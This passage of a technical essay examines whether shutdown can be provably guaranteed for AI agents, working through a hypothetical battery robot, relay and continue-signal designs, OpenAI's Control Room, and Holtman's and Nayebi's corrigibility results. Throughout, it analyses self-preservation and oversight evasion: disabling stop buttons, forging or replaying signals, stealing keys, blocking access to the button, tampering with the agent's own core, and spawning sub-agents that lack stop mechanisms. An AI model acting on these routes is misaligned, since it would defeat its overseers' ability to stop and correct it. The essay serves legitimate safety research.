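Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted changes may be too small to be useful. They also point out that a more capable language model will be better at telling a test from real use, so its internal representations of the two will be further apart. Their definition of safety can be satisfied trivially by giving any agent a small chance of accidental shutdown at every step.

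A more basic problem for the battery robot is that both theorems extend a safe case to similar ones, so they need an agent that already shuts down in the known setting. With an accurate model, the original robot's best plan is to disable the button, so there is no safe case to extend. Intervals have an advantage here because they can make an unsafe planner safe.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

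*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes a general plan for AI safety based on proofs of this kind. Its three parts are the world model and the verifier described earlier, and a specification that defines which effects on the world are acceptable.

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, developed this approach for a research programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. He argues that evaluators can test only a finite list of questions, and a clean result is little evidence about the questions they left out. He wants a guarantee for an infinite family of starting conditions. AI systems would help experts write the world model, but it must be readable because teams of people would have to audit it. It should also express both ordinary probabilities, such as a press probability of 0.5, and what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where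 we can't assign a probability, as with the interval from 0 to 1 for the untested battery.

His example of a specification limits the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. For the robot, we could limit the probability that the button doesn't work when it would have worked if the robot had done nothing. The revised switch utility in the five-part sum penalizes a robot for replacing a dying battery, but this limit does not, because it counts only damage.

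The proofs would be certificates, which a simple program can check even if a powerful and untrusted AI found them. For three steps of work, a certificate could be the list 1, 0.99, 0.9801, 0.970299. Finding a good plan may take a long search, but the checker only has to confirm that each number is at most 0.99 times the one before.

All of this still requires a world model that people can trust. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists sound abstractions of physical laws as a possible approach, but says they "remain challenging to construct".

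### Does the set contain reality?

Critics of the plan think the whole difficulty lies here. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues that the three-part plan only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. His example is a proposal to require proof that synthetic DNA is safe for humans. He says such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

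Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, he argues, we couldn't measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove strong guarantees.

Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems to be verifiable. He added that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday phenomena, and that each branch of engineering has formal models grounded in it. Another commenter doubted that this helps much in practice, because the steps from basic physics to useful models differ from case to case and usually rely on experiments. For example, someone who knew only quantum field theory could not predict the details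 of how water freezes under pressure.

According to another reply in the same discussion, we can prove that a program behaves as specified, even under attack, but proving that it won't harm anything else is much harder because the proof would have to describe everything else. For example, a sequence of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet, and no specification of the program mentions that server.

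Omohundro's reply works quite well for the stop button itself. People designed it, have its circuit diagram, and can choose a design that is easy to model. But the robot can also affect the button through things nobody designed for that purpose. For example, a model of the circuit doesn't cover the robot parking a trolley in front of the button or asking a technician to tidy the cables away.

Wide intervals help only if somebody notices which actions are untested. Suppose the robot has picked up objects 10,000 times without affecting the button, so the table gives "pick up an object" an interval of 0.999 to 1. The battery is an object. If the table counts taking the battery as this action, the planner may take it. The proof is valid for every model in the set, but the real world isn't in the set, even though all 10,000 trials were consistent with the table. Splitting the action would solve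 the problem, but people usually split an action because of false alarms, and this table produces none.

Dalrymple's plan partly addresses this. While the system runs, a monitor would compare what happens with what the world model allows, and a backup policy would take over if the main one failed its safety check. The monitor should catch gradual changes, such as a button that begins to fail in one step out of fifty when the table allows one in a hundred. It would be too late in the battery case, because the first observation that contradicts the table is that the button no longer works.

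### How ARIA changed its plan

The ARIA programme, which has £59 million in funding, set out in 2024 to show that the full plan could work. It aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that predicts the consequences of another AI's actions and keeps it within agreed limits. ARIA wanted to demonstrate this on something like an electricity grid or a supply chain, to help persuade the world to use powerful AI only inside such systems.

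In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the programme had dropped its machine-learning part, which was to receive £18 million. AI was advancing faster than he had expected, and he now thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the programme had meant to develop. ARIA later also cancelled the next round of physical applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

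The second thesis, from May 2026, is by Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director. *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to the pace of AI and the reduced likelihood of a timely international agreement on gatekeepers. The £18 million went to tools that let large numbers of AI agents write models and proofs, and the main goal became making society more resilient. The first applications are in cybersecurity. Energy, transport and medical devices may follow as the tools improve.

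The new thesis keeps much of the original mathematics, including both kinds of uncertainty and specifications that compare an outcome with doing nothing. Ammann also accepts part of the critics' point. She expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check carefully. That can take a lot of work even in one industry. According to ARIA, a team modelling pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals.

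Neither reason for the change concerns whether anyone can show that a world model contains physical reality, and the programme hasn't yet tested that on a gatekeeper in use. Software is easier to start with, because a program's surroundings are mostly other programs, which people can read. The current call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page is for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs and clearly stated assumptions. A separate team then attacks each verified system. If the attackers get in and the proof has no mistake, one of the assumptions must be false.

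## Stopping the agent with a separate verified part

Every proof so far depends on an assumption about the agent's beliefs, its planner or a table of what its actions do. A guarantee with fewer assumptions is easier to check. One way to get one is to build a small device that stops the agent whatever its world model predicts, and to prove the guarantee for that device.

### When the agent's beliefs decide whether it stops

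The off-switch game takes the opposite approach, in which the agent's own reasoning leads it to accept being stopped. The robot wants to maximise the person's utility U, and waiting can pay because the person's decision is evidence about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate how much. If π(U) is the probability that the person lets the robot go ahead, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

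Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0)

They prove that Δ is never negative if the person is perfectly rational, which means allowing the action exactly when U is at least zero. Δ is then positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

For example, let U be 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 4. Waiting for a rational person is worth 8, because the person blocks the bad case. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, so the robot bypasses a person who is wrong more than a third of the time.

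More learning lowers that threshold. Once the robot is 99% sure that U is 10, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so an error rate of 2% is enough for the robot to bypass the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a belief that follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is how fast the person's approval rises with U, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from the person's information, and the second is what it would lose if the person overruled it at random. The paper's example of a large second term is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so the car has good reason to ignore the toddler.

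Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In these calculations, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

The theorem also covers only one decision. If a robot with 99 rounds left proposes something harmful and is told to shut down, it might do better by staying on and proposing something else. Letting the person answer "wait" as well as "stop" removes this reason to stay on, at least for a robot that trusts the person to choose correctly between the two.

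None of this guarantees shutdown for every world model the robot might learn. Two models can meet the same interface while one predicts a careful operator and the other a careless one, and the robot may wait for the operator under the first model but bypass the operator under the second.

### A 5% chance of losing 50

Carey's sign-error example shows how much depends on the robot's beliefs about value. In the simplest game, a person orders one of two actions and the robot decides whether to obey. The safe action is worth 1. The risky one is worth either 2 or -50, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error that makes the loss look like a gain, so it always takes the risky action.

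The fault and the bad outcome coincide in 5% of cases, which contributes 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5 to the average. The other 95% yield at most 2 each, contributing at most 1.9, so the person loses on average whatever they order. Adding a shutdown option halfway through the risky action doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates no benefit from taking it.

The result changes if the programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order. The person first orders the safe action, then orders shutdown if the robot reaches the point where it can shut down. The payoff is 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, so the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This small piece of code makes the game worth playing even though the reward function is still wrong.

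It stops working if the robot can route around the point where the shutdown order applies. The faulty robot expects a rational person to let it continue, and puts the chance of a mistake below 1%, but avoiding even that small chance is worth a detour. The person again loses on average. Carey then tries several payments for shutting down:

| Can the robot avoid the shutdown point? | Payment for shutting down | Best average result for the person |
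|---|---|---|
| No | None | 0.9 |
| Yes | None | Negative |
| Yes | Large | 0, because working robots shut down too |
| Yes, at a small cost | What the robot would have earned by continuing | Positive |
| Yes, at a small gain | What the robot would have earned by continuing | Negative |

The last two rows are for the battery worth 6 and the battery worth 12. Carey mentions that an AI system might find another use for the shutdown button's parts. A payment adjusted to keep the robot exactly indifferent at every moment would leave its choice undefined. If the robot let the person break every tie, it would defer whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, and people would lose most of the benefit of an autonomous robot.

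Checking the robot's beliefs in advance may not reveal the fault. Under one proposal, the robot follows orders for a trial period and then tests whether its model would have predicted them. If the predictions are poor, it defers to the person from then on. Carey describes a robot whose model does not distinguish between two actions. The robot sees the person choose what it takes to be the same action every time, concludes that its predictions are perfect, and then always performs the worse of the two. If the better action was shutting down, the robot passes the test and ignores shutdown orders permanently.

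Carey's small verified module therefore depends on the rest of the system, which must let the module override its actions, have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it, and have some small incentive to keep it. These conditions should hold even if the reward function, the beliefs and the list of actions contain errors. Carey thought such systems were feasible but did not build one.

### Dividing the proof in two

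Engineers already have a method for proving a system safe when they can analyse only part of it. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they prove one component correct on a stated assumption about the others, then check the assumption separately. For components M₁ and M₂, an assumption A and a property P, the rule is:

1. M₁ guarantees P in any system where A holds.
2. M₂ satisfies A.
3. Therefore M₁ and M₂ together guarantee P.

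Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, use this for a system that contains a neural network. They put everything they can model into M₁, leave the network in M₂, and have a program calculate the weakest assumption A that makes M₁ safe. "Weakest" has an exact meaning here:

**For every M₂: M₂ satisfies A if and only if M₁ and M₂ together have P.**

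The "only if" half makes A sufficient for safety, which a generic guarantee requires of its interface. The "if" half makes A necessary as well, so A excludes no component that would have been safe.

The case study is an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. A 24-layer network uses a camera image to estimate how far the plane is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. A simple controller then steers the plane straight, left or right. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

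They first checked that the controller is safe if the network is always right. Then they let the network's estimates be arbitrarily wrong and calculated which sequences of estimates are still safe. The program marks every state outside the limits as an error, then works backwards to mark every state that leads to an error before the network can affect the outcome. The result is a list of the estimates the network must not give at each point.

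The resulting assumption has far fewer states than the controller and aircraft model. With distance divided into three bands, the controller and aircraft model had 99 states and the assumption had 7. With 101 bands, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

It also tolerates many mistakes. When the plane is well to the right of the line and pointing further right, three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable, including one that puts the plane in the centre. All three make the controller turn left. This tolerance matters because, according to the reported error rates, the network puts a plane that is to the right in the centre band about 40% of the time.

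Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that proving a large network satisfies the assumption for every possible camera image is infeasible. They instead run the assumption as a monitor, which aborts as soon as the network gives a forbidden estimate. The monitor has no access to the plane's true position, so it has to use a stricter assumption that refers only to the estimates. In other systems, such an assumption might leave no permitted behaviour.

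In a check of the combined system using error rates from 11,108 images, the plane never broke either limit. But the probability that the monitor aborts approaches one as the journey gets longer. It rises much more slowly for the more accurate network, so better learning still reduces interruptions, although safety doesn't depend on it.

### The weakest assumption about a world model

The same calculation works for the battery robot, with the planner and the robot's body in M₁ and the world model in M₂. This application is our own. Let b be what the model predicts the battery is worth, p the predicted chance of being stopped after working first, and p′ the predicted chance of being stopped after taking the battery. Working is worth 30 − 20p and taking the battery is worth b + 20 − 20p′. If the planner works when the two are equal, the weakest assumption that protects the battery is

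b + 20(p − p′) ≤ 10

An accurate model of the original robot has b = 6, p = 0.5 and p′ = 0, which gives 16, so it fails the assumption. This is the weakest assumption that makes this planner leave the battery alone, so any other condition that does the same must also exclude the accurate model. Work on the interface will not help, and the only remedy is to change something in M₁.

For the planner that ranks the button above the task, the weakest assumption is that the model predicts either a higher chance that the button will function if the agent works than if it takes the battery, or equal chances and at least as much reward from working. An accurate model meets this condition even if the battery is worth 12, but the model that treats the battery as a spare part does not. Before anyone trains a model, we can compare the planners' weakest assumptions to see what each planner needs from it.

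Using a monitor to check the assumption is less promising for the robot than for the aircraft on the taxiway. The aircraft's limits concern two numbers, and the engineers have a model of how steering changes them. For the robot, somebody would have to model every way an action can affect the button. If they already knew that taking this battery was dangerous, they could forbid it directly.

Ideally, M₁'s weakest assumption would be empty, so that every world model satisfies it. This requires a part of M₁ that can stop the robot without using the model.

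### Fallback controllers

A fallback controller is a simple, verified controller that takes over when a complicated one is about to do something dangerous. A small switch selects which one runs the machine. The switch has to transfer control while the fallback can still keep the machine safe, which is often well before anything has gone wrong.

A robot that must not hit a wall shows how the proof works. Its motors limit it to 2 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs 2 metres to stop. The switch measures the distance to the wall ten times a second, and the robot can travel at most 0.2 metres between measurements. The switch therefore applies the brakes whenever the wall is less than 2.2 metres away. If it measures at least 2.2 metres, at least 2 metres will remain at the next measurement, and the robot can still stop in time.

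Repeating this argument at each measurement proves that the robot never hits the wall. The planner and its world model don't appear in the proof, so it holds for any planner and any world model. The assumptions are that the wall doesn't move, the distance sensor is accurate, and the speed limit and brakes work. Engineers can test each of these without looking inside the planner.

A more complicated fallback needs a more complicated proof. In *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018) prove that a simulated car steered by a neural network never leaves a safe region around its path. They look for a function B of the car's state that is at most zero at every starting point, positive at every unsafe point, and falling wherever it equals zero. The car can't reach an unsafe state, because B would first have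 to rise through zero. Their method handled networks with a thousand neurons, but only in a simple model of a car.

That proof covers one fixed controller and one set of equations of motion, so retraining the controller requires a new proof. This would be a serious drawback for an agent that keeps learning, but it hardly matters for a fallback controller, which nobody has to retrain.

For the battery robot, the fallback can be to cut the motors and apply the brakes. An agent that runs an electricity network needs a fallback controller that keeps the power on while people take over, and proving that controller safe may take most of the effort. In both cases, the switch also needs a rule for when to act. A rule like "act if the robot is about to disable the button" would require the switch to predict what will happen to the button, so it would need its own reliable world model.

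### Running only while a signal arrives

Reversing the signal lets the switch work without prediction. The original button sends a signal to stop the robot, so the robot keeps running if the signal never arrives. Suppose instead that the button box sends a "continue" pulse every second until somebody presses the button. A relay, an electrically operated switch, sits between the robot's power supply and its motors and cuts the power if three pulses in a row fail to arrive.

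The battery now powers the transmitter. If the robot takes it, the pulses end and the robot stops about three seconds later. With the battery worth 12 and a press probability of 0.5, the planner may make three different predictions about what happens next:

| What the model predicts after the robot takes the battery | Work first | Take the battery | Choice | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot stops | 20 | 12 | Work | The robot works until somebody presses the button |
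| Nothing changes | 20 | 22 | Battery | The robot stops |
| Nobody can stop the robot | 20 | 32 | Battery | The robot stops |

With the accurate model in the first row, the planner has a reason to protect the button, as Carey required. The other two models are wrong, and the robot damages its button and stops. (For simplicity, the table counts the battery's full value even though the robot may not have time to use it.)

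The guarantee, which we derived for this design, is:

**For every world model, planner and reward function, the motors have no power once the relay has missed three pulses in a row.**

The proof relies only on the relay's timer and the wiring. Unlike the one-line response check, this guarantee doesn't require the model's operations to finish in time, because the relay cuts the power even if the planner has frozen. It ensures that a robot with a broken transmitter can't keep working, but it doesn't strictly ensure preservation, because the robot can still break the button.

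### False stops and forged signals

This design sometimes stops the robot when nobody wants it to. If radio interference destroys 1% of pulses at random, a relay that acted on a single missed pulse would stop the robot about 285 times in an eight-hour day. Waiting for three missed pulses reduces this to about one false stop in 35 working days. Waiting for five reduces it to one in roughly 950 years of daily work, but the robot takes two seconds longer to stop after a real press than it does with three.

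Real interference tends to block several pulses in a row. A steel door or a lift may block the signal for ten seconds, and the robot will then stop every time it goes through. Engineers can add a second transmitter inside the lift, but each new transmitter must also stop transmitting when somebody presses the button. Frequent false stops also tempt the people who work with the robot to bypass the relay.

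The relay must also distinguish a real pulse from a forged one. A plain radio pulse is easy to record and play back. A better relay sends a new random number each second, and the button box returns it with a code calculated from a secret key. The robot then can't reuse a recording of an old answer, and a 128-bit code is practically impossible to guess. But the robot could still steal the key, or carry off the whole button box and keep it powered.

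An accurate model may give the planner a reason to try copying the key. If copying it takes up step 1 and earns 6, then copying is worth 6 + 20 = 26, while working is worth 20. This is the original battery problem again, because the continue signal changes what the robot must do to escape shutdown but doesn't remove the incentive.

That change is still valuable. If the robot stops only when it receives a stop signal, then a cut wire, a flat battery or a blocked antenna leaves it running, and nobody can list every action that might cause such a fault. If it runs only while it receives a continue signal, any of these faults stops it. To keep running without that signal, the robot has to produce exactly the right signal itself or connect the motors to another power source, and it is unlikely to do either by accident. The motors must have no second power supply and no socket that fits a battery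 the robot could take.

So the design protects best against robots with mistaken models and least against robots that model it accurately. Planning as if nobody will press the button has roughly the opposite weakness, so the two may work well together. If the planner assumes that nobody will press the button but still predicts correctly that a transmitter without a battery sends no pulses, working is worth 30, copying the key 26 and taking the battery 12, so the robot works. If its model is wrong about the battery, the relay stops it. This requires a model in which engineers can remove the press without also removing the effect of the dead battery.

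The robot could also block the corridor so that nobody can reach the button. The pulses would then keep coming, and better cryptography can't prevent this. Engineers could require a person to renew the signal every ten minutes, so that a robot soon stops if it keeps people away from the button. But renewing the signal takes time, and people may start doing it out of habit. The robot would also have a reason to persuade or pressure them to renew it, so the guarantee would again depend on their vigilance.

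### A continue signal for language models

OpenAI described a system of this kind in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks the work its models do across the company's research infrastructure, including training, evaluation and data processing. It halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. If Control Room goes down, the models' output also stops.

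凤凰网科技's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Control Room stops a job. A model produces output only when a job sends a request to an inference engine, the software that runs the model. When people or monitoring systems decide to stop a job, Control Room receives its identification number. At the job's next request, the engine checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. The engine also rejects requests by default if somebody switches Control Room off or tampers with it, so damaging the system that grants permission stops the agent, as it does with the relay.

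The 35 seconds come from a cache, which temporarily stores recent permissions so the engine doesn't have to check each one again. An agent that issues one command a second could issue 35 more after the decision to stop it. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. The default refusal already covers all research on its most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research.

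This stop does not depend on the model's beliefs about shutdown or its incentives to continue. It also applies to models with no separate planner, which the proofs about planners don't cover. A language model can't compute its next word without the engine, so it has fewer ways around the switch than a robot with arms.

The decision to stop a job rests partly with monitoring models, which read the reasoning and actions of the model in training and can miss things. Stopping the model's output doesn't undo its earlier actions. A program the agent has already started may keep running, and the engine can't refuse requests from a copy or successor running elsewhere. The agent must also be unable to alter the engine or issue its own permissions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach, among the company's other safeguards. A proof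 that Control Room always works would have to include the sandbox among its assumptions.

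## When the model includes the agent and the agents it builds

An agent that can access the computer it runs on can change the code that is supposed to stop it. Most of the proofs about planners leave this out, because they treat the planner as code that runs outside the world it plans for.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) discusses the same assumption in AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. The paper compares AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them, and nothing in the game can rewrite them.

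This is also a problem for a proof that covers a set of models. AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so if the real environment contains another agent running AIXI, that environment is not in the set, even though the set is enormous, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out. Wyeth and Hutter favour enlarging the set until the agent is no harder to compute than its environments, but this version still needs unlimited computing power. They also study a simpler fix, in which the agent predicts its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. For some sequences of actions, its prediction method never learns an environment that just repeats each action back, but they don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence.

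The battery robot's planner is far simpler than AIXI, so it avoids the computability problem. But its computer is still an object in the room, and an accurate model will include it.

### What "every transition function" leaves out

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) extends the 2019 proof to an agent whose reward function people can update repeatedly. The proof covers every set of states and every transition function, including whichever function best describes the real world.

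The states and transition function do not describe the compute core, which is the agent's computer and its software. Holtman calls the core in the proof "Platonic" because it is a mathematical object that nothing in the modelled world can damage. A real core can lose power, break or run corrupted software, and then the theorem no longer applies to it. Backup batteries deal with power cuts, but deliberate damage by the agent is harder to rule out.

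In the 2019 paper, Holtman moved the reward function into the modelled world, where other processes can change it. In one example, an unstoppable weasel gets into the core and chews the wiring until the reward function is scrambled. No agent can be corrigible in that world, so a proof has to exclude it by assumption. The rest of the agent's machinery is still outside the modelled world.

### Why the planner might open its own casing

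A planner can't measure work directly. In Holtman's example, a sensor counts paperclips and sends the count to input registers, which are small memory cells in the core. The reward function uses the predicted values of those registers. If the model is accurate enough, the planner can compare three ways to get a high value: making paperclips, tampering with the sensor, and writing a number straight into the registers.

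Suppose the battery robot has a similar work counter and its planner ignores the stop button, so working for three steps is worth 30. In step 1 the robot could instead open its casing and rewire the register to read 1,000 in each later step. A successful attempt earns nothing in step 1 and 2,000 over the next two steps, while a failed one earns nothing at all. Even with a 2% chance of success, the attempt is worth 40, so the planner chooses it.

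The code that stops the robot runs on the chips between the input registers and the output registers that control the motors. According to Holtman, the planner will be mostly indifferent to what happens to the atoms in between, and may move some of them to get at the input registers. The structure of the plan explains why. The model may represent the chips as objects, but the plan takes its later actions from the planner, whether or not those chips survive. Destroying the stop code therefore costs nothing in the plan, while in reality it removes the one-line check that guaranteed response. (A relay outside the core would still work, provided the robot leaves that alone too.)

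A less accurate model could be safer here. Holtman notes that some learning systems may come to predict that no physical attack can alter the core, in which case the incentive never appears. But this protection is unreliable, because further learning may correct the mistaken prediction.

### Capping the reward and guarding the core

Holtman's limit on the total value of a plan would stop the robot as soon as its best plan was worth 2,000. Holtman also wants to make tampering unattractive, beginning with a cap M on the reward for each step. In the 2020 design, the cap is twice the output engineers expect. For the robot that is 20, so over three steps tampering is worth 0 + 20 + 20 = 40, more than the 30 from working. A cap of 12 reduces the value of tampering to 24, which is low enough for a three-step job. Over seven steps, however, tampering is worth 72 and working only 70.

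The second measure is a safety zone around the core, with sensors like those in a burglar alarm. The reward for each step becomes

min(M, register value) − β × B × breach

where breach is 1 if the sensors detect something in the zone and 0 otherwise, and B is the most the agent could ever earn under the cap. If the planner predicts a probability p of detection in a single step, a tampering plan is worth at most

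B − pβB = (1 − pβ)B

Holtman considers a plan with a 99% chance of avoiding detection. With β = 200, the expected penalty is 0.01 × 200 × B = 2B, twice the most the agent could gain. For the robot with a cap of 20, B is 60 and the penalty for a detected breach is 12,000. Tampering is worth 40 − 120 = −80, so the robot works instead of tampering.

The p in this calculation is the model's prediction, which may be wrong. Holtman imagines an agent that paints pink polka dots on one of its robots and sends it into the core's building. The learning system has never seen a spotted robot there, and it predicts a 0.027% chance per step that the alarm will go off. With that prediction, our robot values one step of tampering at about 40 − 3 = 37, so it tampers. The actual radar detects the spotted robot at once, but the learning system doesn't correct its prediction in time. The core's software becomes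 corrupted, and the factory explodes.

Holtman doesn't think this is likely, since predicting that radar will detect a robot looks easy compared with driving a car, and engineers can test such predictions in simulation. Even so, the safety zone requires the model to predict a high enough chance of detection for every plan that enters the zone. For our robot, the minimum is about 0.08%. If the real sensors have a blind spot, a perfectly accurate model fails this condition, so the guarantee doesn't hold for every model an agent might learn.

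Raising β above about 620 would deter our robot even at 0.027%. But a very high penalty gives an agent reason to spend its resources on defences around the core, which could endanger people who never meant to attack it. It also makes the agent easier to blackmail. In Holtman's example, an attacker threatens to alter the agent's reward function unless the agent hands over two cars. If the penalty for that change is very large, the agent will hand them over even when the threat is barely credible.

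Holtman's alternative is a honeypot, a button inside a third safety zone. Pressing it earns more than B, and the penalty for a detected breach of its zone is larger than the button's reward but smaller than the penalty for a breach elsewhere. An agent that finds an easy way to fool the sensors should go there first, and pressing the button in the real world then shuts the agent down. The planning world leaves out this shutdown, so the planner has no reason to disable it beforehand. If engineers can read the model, they can also add an imaginary barrier around the core in the planning world instead of building a real one. Both methods still depend on what the model predicts about getting past sensors and barriers.

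### Protecting its own reward function

An accurate self-model also has an advantage. If the agent predicts that a change to its reward function would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to prevent the change, including any change to the part that applies after a button press.

Holtman tested this in the car factory by letting the agent rewrite its own rewards without losing any production. The agent was indifferent to changing the after-press value of a petrol car from −2 to 0.5, since electric cars, at 1, would still be better. It would not raise the value to 1 or more. Holtman proves that the agent prefers to keep the after-press function whenever a press is possible, provided the conditions of the corrigibility proof hold for both the old and the new function.

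This partly answers Soares and colleagues, whose corrected agent had no incentive to preserve its shutdown behaviour. Holtman attributes part of their result to a model in which nothing could change the reward function. But the incentive protects only the agent's own reward function, including in a modified version of itself, and gives the agent no reason to put a stop button on a separate machine.

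### A helper without a stop button

Suppose the battery robot can spend step 1 building a helper, whose work adds 10 to the robot's reward in each of the two remaining steps. Fitting the helper with a receiver for the stop signal reduces the robot's total reward by 1. A press again occurs with probability 0.5, and it stops the robot and any helper that has a receiver.

| Plan | Both stops in the plan | Only the robot's stop deleted | Both stops deleted |
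|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Build a helper with a receiver | 19 | 29 | 39 |
| Build a helper without one | 30 | 40 | 40 |

The planner builds the helper without a receiver in every case. Deleting only the robot's own stop doesn't change the planner's prediction that a press would stop a helper with a receiver, so it has as much reason as before to leave the receiver out. Deleting both stops removes that reason, but the planner still won't give up 1 for a part that does nothing in its plan. If it gave up nothing by including the receiver, it would be indifferent.

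The same thing can happen in counterfactual planning. Holtman points out that an agent builds a sub-agent to increase its reward in the planning world, where copying its safety mechanisms into the sub-agent would not be optimal. The limit on a plan's value applies to what the agent and its sub-agents can achieve together, so the limit may stop the agent before it finishes building its first sub-agent. If the total passes the limit only after a sub-agent is running, the main agent stops but the sub-agent keeps running.

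In the 2019 simulations, the agent could build a second petrol car line run by a sub-agent. A line with a stop function had the same price as one without. The uncorrected agent chose the line it could stop, because petrol cars would lose money after the button press. The corrected agent was indifferent between the two. When it was given a large penalty for states in which it would do badly after a button press, it chose the stoppable line again.

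That penalty works only if the after-press reward counts what the sub-agent makes. Holtman gives the example of a sub-agent that makes petrol engines. The reward function counts finished cars, so an agent loses no reward if this sub-agent never stops, and none of the simulated agents would have a reason to give it a stop function.

A direct penalty for unstoppable sub-agents would need definitions of "sub-agent" and "stopped" without loopholes. Holtman's hardest case is a club the agent funds, where people build engines for fun. After someone presses the button, should the agent disband the club or only stop paying? If the members start another club with their own money, must the agent stop them?

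In 2019, Holtman expected advanced agents to prefer sub-agents they could stop, because they might change their plans and want to redirect those sub-agents. Society could strengthen this preference by making components with a stop function cheaper than those without. These hopes are reasonable, but they depend on prices and on how uncertain the agent is about its future plans, so they don't prove a shutdown guarantee for every world model. In 2021, Holtman described the general problem of stopping every possible sub-agent as "still unsolved".

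Hudson defines a goal as recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and any agents it gives its holder a reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals. The definition assumes that we already know which actions create agents without such goals. We might know this for spawning a new process, but somebody has to work it out for ordering parts, writing a script or funding a club.

### Nayebi's theorem for agents that start other agents

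*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* extends its five-utility assistant to a game of T rounds, with an action called spawn that starts a new agent from given code, weights or a prompt. The assistant is corrigible if three things hold in every round before shutdown, and it otherwise pursues its task:

- A request to shut down takes effect.
- The assistant's move neither interferes with the switch nor raises the expected loss of human control above what doing nothing would cause.
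- Every agent it spawns meets these same conditions in all later rounds.

The assistant maximises the same weighted sum as in the single-round theorems, added up over the rounds, with each round counting γ times as much as the one before. Theorem 3 assumes that spawned agents inherit the five utilities. It also assumes that the learned sum for each round is never off by more than ε_model, and that the planner's total falls short of the best one by at most ε_ctrl. Finally, each of the safety margins Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ must be larger than

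ε₀ = 2B_max γ / (1 − γ)

where B_max is the largest possible reward in one round. The probability that the assistant ever fails to wait, lies or incurs an impact penalty is then at most

(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model / (1 − γ)) × C × (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1))

where C is the sum of 1/(Δⱼ − ε₀) over the three margins.

The proof corrects one bad decision in round t and compares the totals. The correction gains at least Δⱼ in that round. It may also change later rounds, and ε₀ is the largest loss this could cause, so each margin Δⱼ must exceed ε₀. A gain in round t counts only γᵗ times as much as a gain at the start, so the same planning error allows more failures in later rounds, which is why the sum in the bound grows. If both errors are zero, the bound is zero for any number of rounds.

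The condition on the margins is very hard to meet. Δ₃ is less than α₄, and B_max is more than 4α₄ because the first three weights are all larger than α₄. So Δ₃ can exceed ε₀ only if γ is below 1/9, which means a reward two rounds away counts for at most about 1.2% of a reward now. The 2025 version of the paper gives a looser limit of 1/3 when the mildest impact penalty is −1, but its argument raises α₄ without also raising the weights that must stay above it. For larger γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, but clipping each round's reward to between −c and c also limits each margin to 2c, so the condition still fails once γ reaches 1/2.

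If the weights are 200, 102, 101, 100 and 1, with B = 1, γ = 0.05 and both errors equal to 0.01, the bound on the probability of failure is about 7% for two rounds and more than 100% for three. An assistant that considered only the present round would have a lower bound, about 0.15% per round or 15% over a hundred rounds, because each round would be a single-round game. However, it could not plan ahead.

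The theorem separately bounds the loss of human control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, but this bound is very weak. Over ten rounds without any failure, it allows a probability of about 95% that people lose nearly all control.

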